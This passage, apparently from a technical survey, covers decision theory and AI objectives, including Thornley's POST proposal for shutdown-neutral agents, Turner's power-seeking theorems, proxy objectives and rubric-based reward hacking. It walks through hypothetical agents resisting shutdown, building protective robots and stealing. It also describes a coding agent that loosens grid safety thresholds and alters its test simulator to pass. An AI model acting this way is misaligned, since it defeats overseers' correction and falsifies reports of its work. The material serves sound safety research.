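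Tarsney also proved that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. In an example with three outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get the other two at even odds. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An easily pleased agent, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 4/5 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, gets 1/2 and 3/5. Relabelling the outcomes doesn't change this, so every member of the first agent's orbit favours ruling out an outcome, while every member of the second's favours raising a probability. The matching orbits of preferences divide in the same way, so this result also limits predictions about power but doesn't affect the equivalence.

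Power is a better guide to an agent's choices when the agent has a chance to gain almost all of it. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would have little reason to prefer another position, whatever it wanted. Tarsney thought instrumental convergence might predict relatively little in a world of many strong competitors, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things the agent may value. He allowed that future AI systems might predictably have values that disincline them to seek power, and did not argue that their goals will be random.

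## Preferences that no utility function can represent

All the counts so far concerned agents with coherent preferences. An agent built to maximise a utility function has such preferences automatically, but a designer who specifies preferences directly may choose ones that violate an axiom, by accident or on purpose. No utility function then represents those preferences, and the agent can have incentives that no utility function would give it.

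### Cycles, gaps and absolute priorities

Suppose the booking program serves a family of three and prefers whatever the majority prefers. One member ranks Amsterdam above Bangkok above Cardiff, another ranks Bangkok above Cardiff above Amsterdam, and the third ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam above Bangkok. Each ranking is coherent, but two members prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, two prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, and two prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, so the program's preferences form a *cycle*. As with Pac-Man's circular preferences among the cherry, the apple and death, no utility function represents them.

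The cycle leaves the program without a best option when all three cities are available. Its designer has to add a rule, such as comparing two cities and then comparing the winner with the remaining one. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons then decides which city the program books. If it starts with Amsterdam and Bangkok, it books Cardiff, but if it starts with Bangkok and Cardiff, it books Amsterdam.

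Preferences are *incomplete* if they have gaps. An agent has a gap between two options if it prefers neither, and would still prefer neither if one of them were slightly improved. In an example from *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), a customer has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. If she found them equally good, adding chocolate chips, which she likes, to the mint would make her prefer the mint. But she may still have no preference. A utility function would then have to give pistachio the same utility as mint both with and without chips, which is impossible because she prefers the mint with chips to the plain mint.

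Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This lack of preference is a gap if it persists when one option gets slightly better or worse. Human gaps tend to be small. Thornley has no preference between mint and pistachio ice cream, for example, but adding raisins to the mint would be enough to make him prefer the pistachio. He sees no reason why an artificial agent's gaps should be limited in size.

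A designer may also want *lexicographic* preferences, in which one consideration takes absolute priority over another, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary. Suppose a delivery robot must minimise the chance of injuring anyone, and may consider punctuality only to break ties. It prefers a punctual delivery to a late one, and a late one to an injury. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes continuity as the demand for a break-even point, which here would be a gamble between punctual delivery and injury that the robot finds exactly as good as being late. No such gamble exists, because the robot prefers being late to any gamble that carries a chance of injury, and prefers being punctual when there is no such chance.

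Giving injuries a very large negative utility doesn't reproduce this priority. If a punctual delivery has a utility of 1, a late one 0.9 and an injury minus one million, the robot will still accept a risk of injury of nearly one in ten million to arrive on time. Under the strict priority it accepts no extra risk, which may not be what the designer wants either. Almost every movement changes the chance of an injury slightly, so two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, and the robot stays in its depot if that is the safest place. The designer could have it ignore very small differences in risk, but this can create a cycle. In a long series of routes, each slightly faster and riskier than the one before, the robot prefers every route to its predecessor but prefers the first route to the last.

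### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley proposes deliberately leaving gaps in an AI agent's preferences so that it won't resist being shut down. An agent that expects to achieve more by running for longer has a reason to resist. Thornley cites two theorems showing that agents with complete preferences that also meet some mild conditions will rarely be neutral about when they stop. Even if such an agent finds a short run and a long run equally good, any small improvement to the long run makes it prefer the long run.

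His alternative is to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. A trajectory is roughly the agent's life, a sequence of states and actions that ends in shutdown. An agent that cares about paperclips might prefer a life with five paperclips to one of the same length with four. But it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however many paperclips each contains.

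Ordinary training would not produce such an agent, because it tends to reward one fixed choice in each situation. Thornley's method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevents it from observing or remembering what it chose before. The agent's best policy is then to choose the length at random. Thornley and his coauthors found that this worked well with simple agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. His argument that it would also work with more capable agents is theoretical.

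Thornley argues that choosing between lengths at random wouldn't lead a competent agent to resist shutdown some of the time. Such an agent never chooses between fixed lengths, because whatever it does, it assigns some probability to every length it considers possible. All its options are therefore lotteries over the same set of lengths, and POST allows preferences between these. He then adds the condition, which he expects competent agents to meet, that an agent with no preference between several results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, someone with no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin.

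Thornley derives *Neutrality* from these conditions. If option X is at least as good as option Y given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X, regardless of how the two options affect the probabilities of the lengths. He illustrates this with an agent that wants paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of running for only one step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
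| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown means making one fewer paperclip but makes a second step much more likely, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares 1 paperclip with 0 if there is one step, and 3 with 2 if there are two, so it allows shutdown. It would still do so if resisting meant losing only a thousandth of a paperclip and made a second step almost certain.

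### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't apply when one option is better at one length and worse at another. Suppose the agent earns money for its user. It can earn $1 now by exploiting an opportunity, or invest and collect $3 at the second step if it is still running. Exploiting is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late.

Thornley's stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, covers such cases. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

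u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ) > u₁(Y₁) + u₂(Y₂) + … + uₙ(Yₙ)

Here Xᵢ is the lottery that option X gives if the agent runs for length i, and uᵢ is a utility function for lotteries over trajectories of that length. Each uᵢ exists because Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences within any single length satisfy all four axioms. An ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability that the option gives to that length, but Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out.

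The sum requires a common scale for utilities at different lengths. Thornley adapts a method of Ramsey's, in which the designer trains the agent to be indifferent between two gambles. In both, the agent has even chances of a short and a long life. One adds a dollar if the life is short, and the other adds a dollar if it is long. Indifference between the two means that an extra dollar counts equally at either length. The preference for investing then follows in four steps:

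1. Investing yields $0 in a short life and $3 in a long one. Compare it with a gamble G that gives even chances of a short life with $0 and a long life with $2.50. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to G.
2. Transfer $1.25 from G's long life to its short one, so that the new gamble, H, yields $1.25 at either length. Because a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the agent is indifferent between G and H.
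3. Exploiting yields $1 at either length, so by Neutrality the agent prefers H to exploiting.
4. By transitivity, it prefers investing to exploiting.

When there are more than two lengths, Thornley repeats the transfer as many times as needed and uses a weak form of independence to show that the agent stays indifferent each time.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect how long it will run. It can still make sacrifices to avoid accidents, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, and a robot wrecked by a car has not received that signal.

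Such an agent can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of shutdown before then is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. Stealing earns a dollar more than working whether or not the agent is shut down, so the agent steals, although this cuts the user's expected gain from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid illegal acts, which they could not do if it resisted.

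Neutrality doesn't rule out all resistance. If the agent resists and survives, it might take this as evidence of its power and expect to make ten paperclips at the second step. Resisting would then yield 10 paperclips instead of 3 in the longer life, but 0 instead of 1 in the shorter one. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice. If a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, Neutrality+ favours resisting, because the paperclips across the two lives total 10 with resistance and 4 without. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice. Surviving after weak resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his more realistic version, its effort raises the chance of a second step by only 0.0001.

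The gaps disappear once the agent is in use, since Neutrality+ ranks all lotteries over the same lengths. Even so, no utility function over trajectories represents that ranking, because it violates independence, as three of Thornley's lotteries show:

| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1, with probability 0.8 | $6, with probability 0.2 |
| Y | $1, with probability 0.2 | $5, with probability 0.8 |
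| Z | never | $1, with probability 1 |

The agent prefers X to Y, because X is as good in a short life and better in a long one. Now suppose a coin toss replaces either option with Z half the time. The average in a long life is about $1.83 for the mixture of X and Z and $2.78 for the mixture of Y and Z, because Y's good result accounts for a larger share of the long lives. The agent therefore prefers the mixture containing Y, and this reversal violates independence.

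Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman have tried to achieve something similar with utility functions, using designs whose agents act as if they were certain that shutdown would never happen. Thornley objects that these agents have no incentive to keep their off switches working, and that they would invest for a future they are extremely unlikely to see.

### Would the agent keep its gaps?

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose the ice-cream customer starts with mint and chocolate chips. She has no preference between that and pistachio, so she may swap. She has no preference between pistachio and plain mint either, so she may swap again, giving up the chocolate chips and getting nothing in return. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences before trading, by placing pistachio on a single scale with the other options. If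 Thornley's agent did the same for trajectories of different lengths, it could acquire a preference about shutdown.

Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. It may swap chocolate-chip mint for pistachio as long as it then refuses the plain mint. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes a present preference depend on past events. Thornley argues that a designer only needs to know that resolute choice is possible, and that it clearly is, because people can make plans and keep to them.

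Jeremy Gillen, a critic of the proposal, argued that an agent able to plan its own future choices would choose to complete its preferences. In his example, an agent has a 90% chance of being lucky and a 10% chance of being unlucky. It learns which it is, then either shuts itself down or carries on. It would rather carry on lucky than carry on unlucky, but it has no preference between shutting down and either of these. If it shuts down half the time in either case, it has a 45% chance of carrying on lucky and a 5% chance of carrying on unlucky.

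The agent can do better by committing beforehand to shut down whenever it is unlucky, and four times in nine when it is lucky. Shutdown still has a probability of 50%, but the agent carries on only when it is lucky. By Neutrality, the agent should make this commitment, because it makes the longer life better and the shorter one no worse. Once committed, the agent behaves as if it preferred shutdown to carrying on when unlucky. A utility function can represent this behaviour, for example by assigning 1 to shutdown, 1 to carrying on when lucky and 0 to carrying on when unlucky.

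Thornley acknowledges a similar effect, which he calls *managing the news*, and his example is more worrying because it involves resisting shutdown. Before a coin toss, an agent can build a robot that will protect it from shutdown only if the coin lands on the side that brings high earnings. Building the robot raises the agent's expected earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its earnings in a short life unchanged at $2, so the agent builds it if it costs nothing.

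But if the robot costs $1, the totals under Neutrality+ are 4.5 without it and about 3.3 with it, so the agent doesn't build it. Thornley thinks people can often make such commitments expensive. He also expects a neutral agent to commit itself in the cheapest way available, which people would probably notice easily. He gives much the same reply to the worry that an agent might rewrite its own preferences. These replies suggest the risk is smaller, but Gillen's argument still succeeds wherever an agent can bind its future self at almost no cost.

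Gillen also doubted that gaps are useful in an agent that makes resolute plans. Sami Petersen has defended a rule under which such an agent arbitrarily picks one of its acceptable plans at the start and keeps to it. An agent with complete preferences could have behaved the same way, so Gillen argued that the designers might as well pick complete preferences themselves. Petersen answers that the agent's preferences did not require that plan, and it could have picked another.

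Some capable systems may also never become coherent. The essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests an economy as an example. Suppose some people care a lot about floods and spend their money preparing for one. If no flood comes, they have less wealth and so less influence over what the economy produces. What the economy produces in dry years therefore depends on how likely a flood was, which violates independence. Economies nevertheless become better at achieving things over time. The essay is tentative about this example because it has no mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from invaders or thieves.

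### Preferences over events

Abram Demski objected instead to the idea that utilities must be assigned to complete worlds. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he criticised the view that a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a number to every possible physical configuration of the universe. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, that function must include a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

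Demski preferred a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns values directly to events it can think about, such as a parcel arriving today. A complete world would be an event that specifies everything, and the framework doesn't require any such event to exist. It does require the values to fit together. If events A and B cannot both happen, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

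For example, suppose the parcel arrives today with probability 0.6 and tomorrow with probability 0.2, and the agent values these events at 10 and 5. It must then value "today or tomorrow" at (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 5)/0.8 = 8.75.

Demski's main example is a button that an agent may press on any day. The utility is 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. A program that calculates utility from a complete history would search for the day the agent presses the button. If the agent never presses it, the search never ends, so no program can compute this utility function for every history. But the agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can update each day. If that probability is 0.9, its situation is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. As days pass without a press, the probability and the value both fall.

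One reviewer of Demski's essay agreed that defining preferences over physical configurations is a real problem, but thought the framework only hinted at a solution. The reviewer also gave a case in which the event values are as hard to compute as the utility function. In it, the button gets pressed if and only if a randomly chosen computer program eventually halts, and no algorithm can compute the probability of that event. Demski noted that an agent reasoning the way he favoured might put off a task forever while always believing it would eventually stop delaying. He later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, since one can define utility over events without giving up computability.

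Demski's proposal changes what a designer has to write, but it doesn't necessarily change the incentives. If a utility function over worlds exists, the value of an event is the function's average over the worlds in which that event occurs, and both descriptions lead to the same choices. The event version can also cover agents for which nobody could write a function over worlds.

### Coherent preferences that no reward expresses

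In reinforcement learning, designers usually write a reward function instead of a utility function over whole histories. A *Markov* reward depends only on the agent's current state, its action and sometimes the next state. Some preferences satisfy all four axioms, but no Markov reward can represent them.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, though any of the four directions will do. The state is the agent's position. A Markov reward can favour going north from a particular square, but it cannot depend on whether the agent has just turned, because the position doesn't record the previous move. As a result, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. A utility function over whole paths can represent this preference by assigning 1 to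 every straight path and 0 to the rest. The designer could also add the previous move to the state and reward the agent for repeating it.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, reward could express only a fraction of these sets. They devised efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. However, the answer depends on the environment, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

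What must preferences satisfy, beyond the four axioms, to match a reward? Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, started with *memorylessness*, which requires an agent's preferences between possible futures from a given state not to depend on how it reached that state. The traveller who wants one week in Bangkok and one in Cardiff violates this if the state records only where she is, since her preference for the second week depends on the first. With memorylessness added to the axioms, the utility of a history that begins with transition t and continues with h has the form

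u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t)·u(h)

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive number that scales everything afterwards. This is still not a plain sum. Suppose a bus's state records its position but not its passengers, and that after it picks up a group, every later delay counts double. Doubling doesn't change which of two futures is better, so the preferences are memoryless, but the reward for a delay still depends on what happened earlier. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh showed that the usual sum of rewards needs a stronger axiom.

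Bowling and colleagues formulated an axiom that covers both the plain sum and *discounting*, in which later rewards count for less. For the plain sum, take any two histories, h₁ and h₂, and toss a coin to decide which one happens. Before the toss, the agent must add a transition t to the start of one of them. The axiom requires it to be indifferent about which:

½(t, then h₁) + ½h₂ ~ ½(t, then h₂) + ½h₁

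The symbol ~ means indifference. The bus fails this test. Let t be picking up the group, h₁ a delay (utility −10), and h₂ no delay (utility 0). If the pickup comes before the delay, the gamble is worth ½ × (−20) + ½ × 0 = −10. If it comes before the history without a delay, the gamble is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (−10) = −5.

Their general axiom includes a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the plain sum is the case where every discount is 1. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that preferences satisfy the four axioms and this additional one if and only if some Markov reward represents them through the formula u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h). Without the additional axiom, a designer can still define the reward for each step as the change in the utility of the history so far, but calculating that reward may require remembering the entire past.

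Abel and colleagues mention other ways to specify tasks, including linear temporal logic, which can state conditions such as "always" and "eventually", and reward machines, which capture the structure of a task. They note that many of these alternatives allow more general kinds of task than the ones they studied.

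## Utility functions that are linear in features of the state

A Markov reward can give every state its own number, but nobody can choose a separate number for each of a trillion states, so designers usually reward things they can measure. Pac-Man gains points for eating dots, a football program for scoring touchdowns, and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube.

A *feature* is a measured property of a state, and a *linear utility function* is a weighted sum of features:

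u(s) = w₁·f₁(s) + w₂·f₂(s) + … + w_d·f_d(s)

Here fᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, and wᵢ is its weight. A designer who measures twenty features has twenty weights to set, however many states there are.

Suppose the booking program gives each dollar of a trip's price a weight of −1 and each hour of flying a weight of −30. Cutting an hour from the flight is then worth $30, whether the flight takes two hours or twenty. A weighted sum fixes one rate of exchange between any two features. It also can't make the value of one feature depend on the level of another, so it can't represent a traveller who likes heat only near a beach.

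These limits depend on the list of features. A designer could add "hot and near a beach" as a feature. With one feature for every state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, every utility function would be a weighted sum of the features. The restriction comes from keeping the list short, which also makes the method practical.

### Relabelling states and rearranging weights

Turner's power-seeking theorems rely on counting every relabelling of the outcomes, but few relabellings of a linear function are linear. Suppose the booking program records only whether a flight is direct (weight 2) and whether the destination is warm (weight 1). The four kinds of trip then have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and there are 24 ways to assign these utilities to the four kinds. In a weighted sum, a direct flight must add the same amount to a warm trip as to a cold one. Only 8 of the 24 assignments meet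 this requirement, even if the designer may add a constant to every utility. Only 48 of 40,320 assignments are linear when there are three yes-or-no features with weights of 1, 2 and 4, and only 384 of about 21 trillion are linear when there is a fourth feature with weight 8.

Turner saw this as a weakness in his earlier theorems. Most permutations of "eat dots" assign high and low rewards to states without following any simple rule based on what the agent observes, and no designer would write them. He therefore repeated the counting argument, this time permuting the feature weights. The orbit of a set of weights contains every way of rearranging them among the features, and each rearrangement gives a linear function that a designer could write.

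His main example is a small grid. The agent starts in the middle, goes left or right, and can stop at any square it reaches. The left side has an empty square and a triangle, and the right side has an empty square, a circle and a star. The agent maximises its average reward per step, so only the square where it settles matters in the long run.

If every square can have its own reward, the agent has two places to settle on the left and three on the right. Turner's theorem guarantees that at least half of each orbit favours going right, because the three squares on the right include one full copy of the pair on the left, but not two. A direct count for five different rewards gives three-fifths. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the shape under the agent. Both empty squares are then worth zero whatever the weights, so only the triangle, circle and star can have nonzero value, and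 two of those three are on the right. At least two-thirds of the rearrangements of any three weights make going right at least as good as going left, so restricting the designer to features strengthens the tendency to go right here.

Other features behave differently. Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0) and its reward is w₁x + w₂y, where x and y are its coordinates. In one grid, going up leads only to (0, 1), while going right can lead to (1, 0). Whenever going up is strictly best, swapping the two weights makes going right strictly best, so going right is optimal for at least half of the weightings in each orbit.

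In another grid, going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The theorem doesn't apply here because swapping x and y never turns a point on the left into one on the right. If both weights are −1, the agent can get 2 on the left and at most −1 on the right. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so the whole orbit favours going left. If both weights are 1, the whole orbit favours going right. Reversing both signs would exchange the two sides, but that changes the weights instead of rearranging them.

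According to Turner, a symmetry between states carries over to features if swapping two states and then measuring the features gives the same result as measuring the features and then swapping them. The shapes meet this condition. Moving from the triangle to the circle and then noting the shape gives "circle", as does noting "triangle" and then swapping the two labels. The condition fails in the mirrored grid because moving from one side to the other reverses the signs of the coordinates, and exchanging x and y cannot do that.

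The choice of features can also remove a tendency altogether. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome by dying and a thousand by surviving. If each outcome has its own utility, a thousand times as many relabellings favour survival as favour death. But if the only features are whether the agent is dead and whether it is alive, the designer has two weights to set. Swapping them turns every function that favours survival into one that favours death, so the ratio falls from 1,000:1 to 1:1.

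### The plausible set

Turner generalised these cases to any method of specification. Let D be the *plausible set*, which contains the utility functions that the method could in practice produce. With A, B and f as in the definition of retargetability, let φ₁, …, φₙ be relabellings that switch the agent's choice from A to B. The count carries over to D if D meets a closure condition:

for every u in D with f(A | u) > f(B | u), the function φᵢ·u is also in D, for i = 1, …, n

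Whenever the method can produce an objective that favours A, it must also be able to produce the n relabelled versions that favour B. If this holds and the relabelled versions are all distinct, at least n times as many plausible members of each orbit favour B as favour A. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* calls an orbit's plausible members the "orbit inside Θ".

In the Pac-Man example, the guarantee weakens when the plausible set is missing part of an orbit. Suppose a designer's method can produce only two of the six utility functions in the earlier table. One gives 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, and the other swaps the values for death and the cherry. Swapping the values for death and the apple in either function gives one outside the plausible set, so the guarantee drops from 2:1 to 1:1. Adding a function that favours death makes the closure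 condition harder to satisfy, since its relabellings must be plausible too. Adding one that favours survival can only make the condition easier to satisfy.

The condition also explains why instrumental convergence appeared in the pixel example once utility no longer depended on actions. When utility could depend on actions, swapping the sixteen histories that follow pixel 1 with the sixteen that follow pixel 2 balanced the two moves. A utility function that ignores actions must give all sixteen histories after pixel 1 the same value, because the agent sees the same frozen image in each. Swapping would give that one value to all the histories after pixel 2, where the agent sees different things, and would give the frozen histories values that depend on which buttons the agent pressed. The resulting utility function depends on actions, so it is outside the plausible set and the argument for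 balance fails.

Turner thought real specification methods are expressive enough for the condition to hold where it matters, but he did not test this on actual reward functions.

### Positive weights, negative weights and weak learners

Turner also considered an agent trained to play StarCraft II, a strategy game about gathering resources and building armies, against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The reward is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds when the game ends. If every weight is zero, training has no effect and the untrained agent soon loses. If every weight is negative, the agent learns to get rid of its resources, and once it has none, it gains nothing by avoiding defeat. If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires staying in the game.

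Rearranging the weights among the resources never changes how many are positive, so counting within orbits is of little help here. The prediction depends mainly on which signs a designer would plausibly choose, and a designer who wants a competent player will make some of the weights positive.

A reader objected that negative weights could also lead an agent to seek power. An agent that starts with huge stocks might build factories to use them up faster, or cripple its opponent first so it could do so safely. Turner agreed that some games would have this effect, but said his claim concerned StarCraft as people play it, where players start with little. The effect of a weight's sign therefore depends on the environment.

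An agent's behavior under such a reward also depends on how well it can learn. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli considered a reward for Montezuma's Revenge that adds a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, which contains a key. No choice of amounts makes it leave, because it never finds out that other rooms contain rewards.

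A better learner might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, the learner stays in the first room with the key. Swapping the weights makes it leave to get the sword. (A learner that could collect both items would leave under any positive weights.) Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect in this way. If so, the same set of linear objectives could produce a strong tendency to seek power in a capable agent and none in a weak one.

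### Features the designer leaves out

All these counts take the list of features as given, but a designer may also leave out something people care about, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an agent keeps optimising such an incomplete objective.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, increasing one requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum. The person gives a robot a *proxy*, a utility function that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

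Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The figures below show one possible course of events, in which no attribute can fall below zero.

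| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

As the proxy increases, true utility first rises from 16 to 20, then falls. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.14 while true utility falls by 1.86.

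Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. Their Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which true utility ends up below any given level, whatever optimisation method the robot uses. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must always make it either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

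The theorems cover any continuous proxy that increases with its attributes, including a weighted sum. Maximising the output of a model trained on people's comparisons would cause the same loss if that output depended on the same incomplete list of attributes. The result depends heavily on the assumption that attributes compete. If diversity reliably brought in revenue, a system that maximised revenue would have an incentive to preserve diversity.

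One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to have the robot keep every missing attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided the proxy matches true utility while those attributes stay fixed. But the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of attributes. The remedy may also achieve nothing. In the first row of the table, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, and the robot can't improve the proxy by dividing the remaining two differently between revenue and engagement.

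Another remedy is for the person to revise the proxy regularly or switch the robot off. If the robot might destroy resources for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly, the person can guarantee some improvement by updating the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at the start. At the best point all four attributes matter equally by this measure, so the person should switch the robot off.

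Combining the two remedies leads to the best state, given further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the constraint. At each stage, the proxy contains the attribute that matters most and the one that matters least, and the robot keeps the rest fixed. In the example, the robot would first trade diversity for revenue until both reached 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. True utility would rise from 16 to 18 and then to 20. The person has to know which attributes matter most at each stage, including those that are hard to measure, and the robot must not interfere when the person changes the proxy.

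### Later theory on incomplete objectives

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion, using a model from economics in which an agent divides limited effort among several tasks. The model assumes that training has given the agent some concern for what the designer really wants. The agent's weight on a quality that the evaluation measures is λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the reward for that quality, w is its true importance, and λ is the influence of the evaluation. The agent's weight on a quality that the evaluation leaves out is only (1 − λ)w.

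Suppose two qualities are equally important but the evaluation measures only one of them, λ is 0.5, and r and w are both 1. The agent's weights are then 1 for the measured quality and 0.5 for the other. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality and 20% on the other. An even split would be best, so the agent neglects the unmeasured quality but doesn't drive it to the minimum.

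Wang and Huang also argued that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and they assumed that a fixed share of these pairs each add a separate quality to evaluate, such as whether the agent used one tool's output correctly in another. The share of qualities that evaluation covers then falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. This argument assumes that each quality needs its own check, but one test of the finished work might cover many pairs.

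Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about the designer's values an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their bound is

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v, q)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. The threshold v is the expected value below which the result counts as catastrophic. The number q is close to the value the designer could expect if the agent optimised a reward unrelated to the designer's values. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If v is 0.5 and q is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. Twenty weights stored at 32 bits each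 contain 640 bits, plus whatever information the choice of features adds.

The bound assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A linear utility function assumes nearly the opposite, because each weight applies to every state. If people's values were a weighted sum of twenty known features, twenty weights would be enough to specify them. Marklund and colleagues extended the result to groups of outcomes that share a value and argued that the number of bits needed could still be enormous, but they left other kinds of generalisation to future work.

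In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could add a penalty for either trick, but could not list every trick in advance.

The bound applies to reward models trained on people's choices as well as to rewards that a designer writes by hand, so eliciting preferences doesn't avoid it. It does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as those used to train an agent to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting how hard the agent optimises, for example by keeping it close to its original behaviour or stopping training early. They prove that, under a mild condition, an agent limited in this way can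 use some objective with very little information to do better than an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's values.

Adding features can also cause problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward function that slightly rewards something useful only as a step towards a goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of M but takes a cycle of 100 steps, so the agent averages M/100 per step. If the function also gives M/20 for each step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent gets more reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

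### Weighted checklists for language models

Companies now train language models on objectives very close to a linear utility function. In *rubric-based* reinforcement learning, each question comes with a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. Another model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks. The criteria are the features, and the response of the model being trained corresponds to the state.

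Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, then had three leading AI models judge the results. In the medical run with an accurate verifier, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

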